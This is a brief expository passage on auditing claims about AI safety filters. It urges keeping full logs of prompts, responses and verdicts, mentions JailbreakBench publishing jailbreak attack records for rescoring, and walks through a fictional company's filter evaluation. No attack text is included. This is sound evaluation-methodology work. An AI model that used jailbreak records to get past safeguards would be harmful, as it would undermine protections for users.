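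Developers should save every prompt, response and verdict from the start. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't enough, and they found that testers often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards without very detailed records. JailbreakBench publishes such records for the attacks submitted to it, so outsiders can score the responses again with their own judge.

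An outsider with only the fictional company's announcement could have reduced the 820 requests to 480, recalculated the bound and found the rival's preprint. Once the company named the open model behind its filter, the outsider could also have run the same requests on that model and seen that the filter had little to stop.
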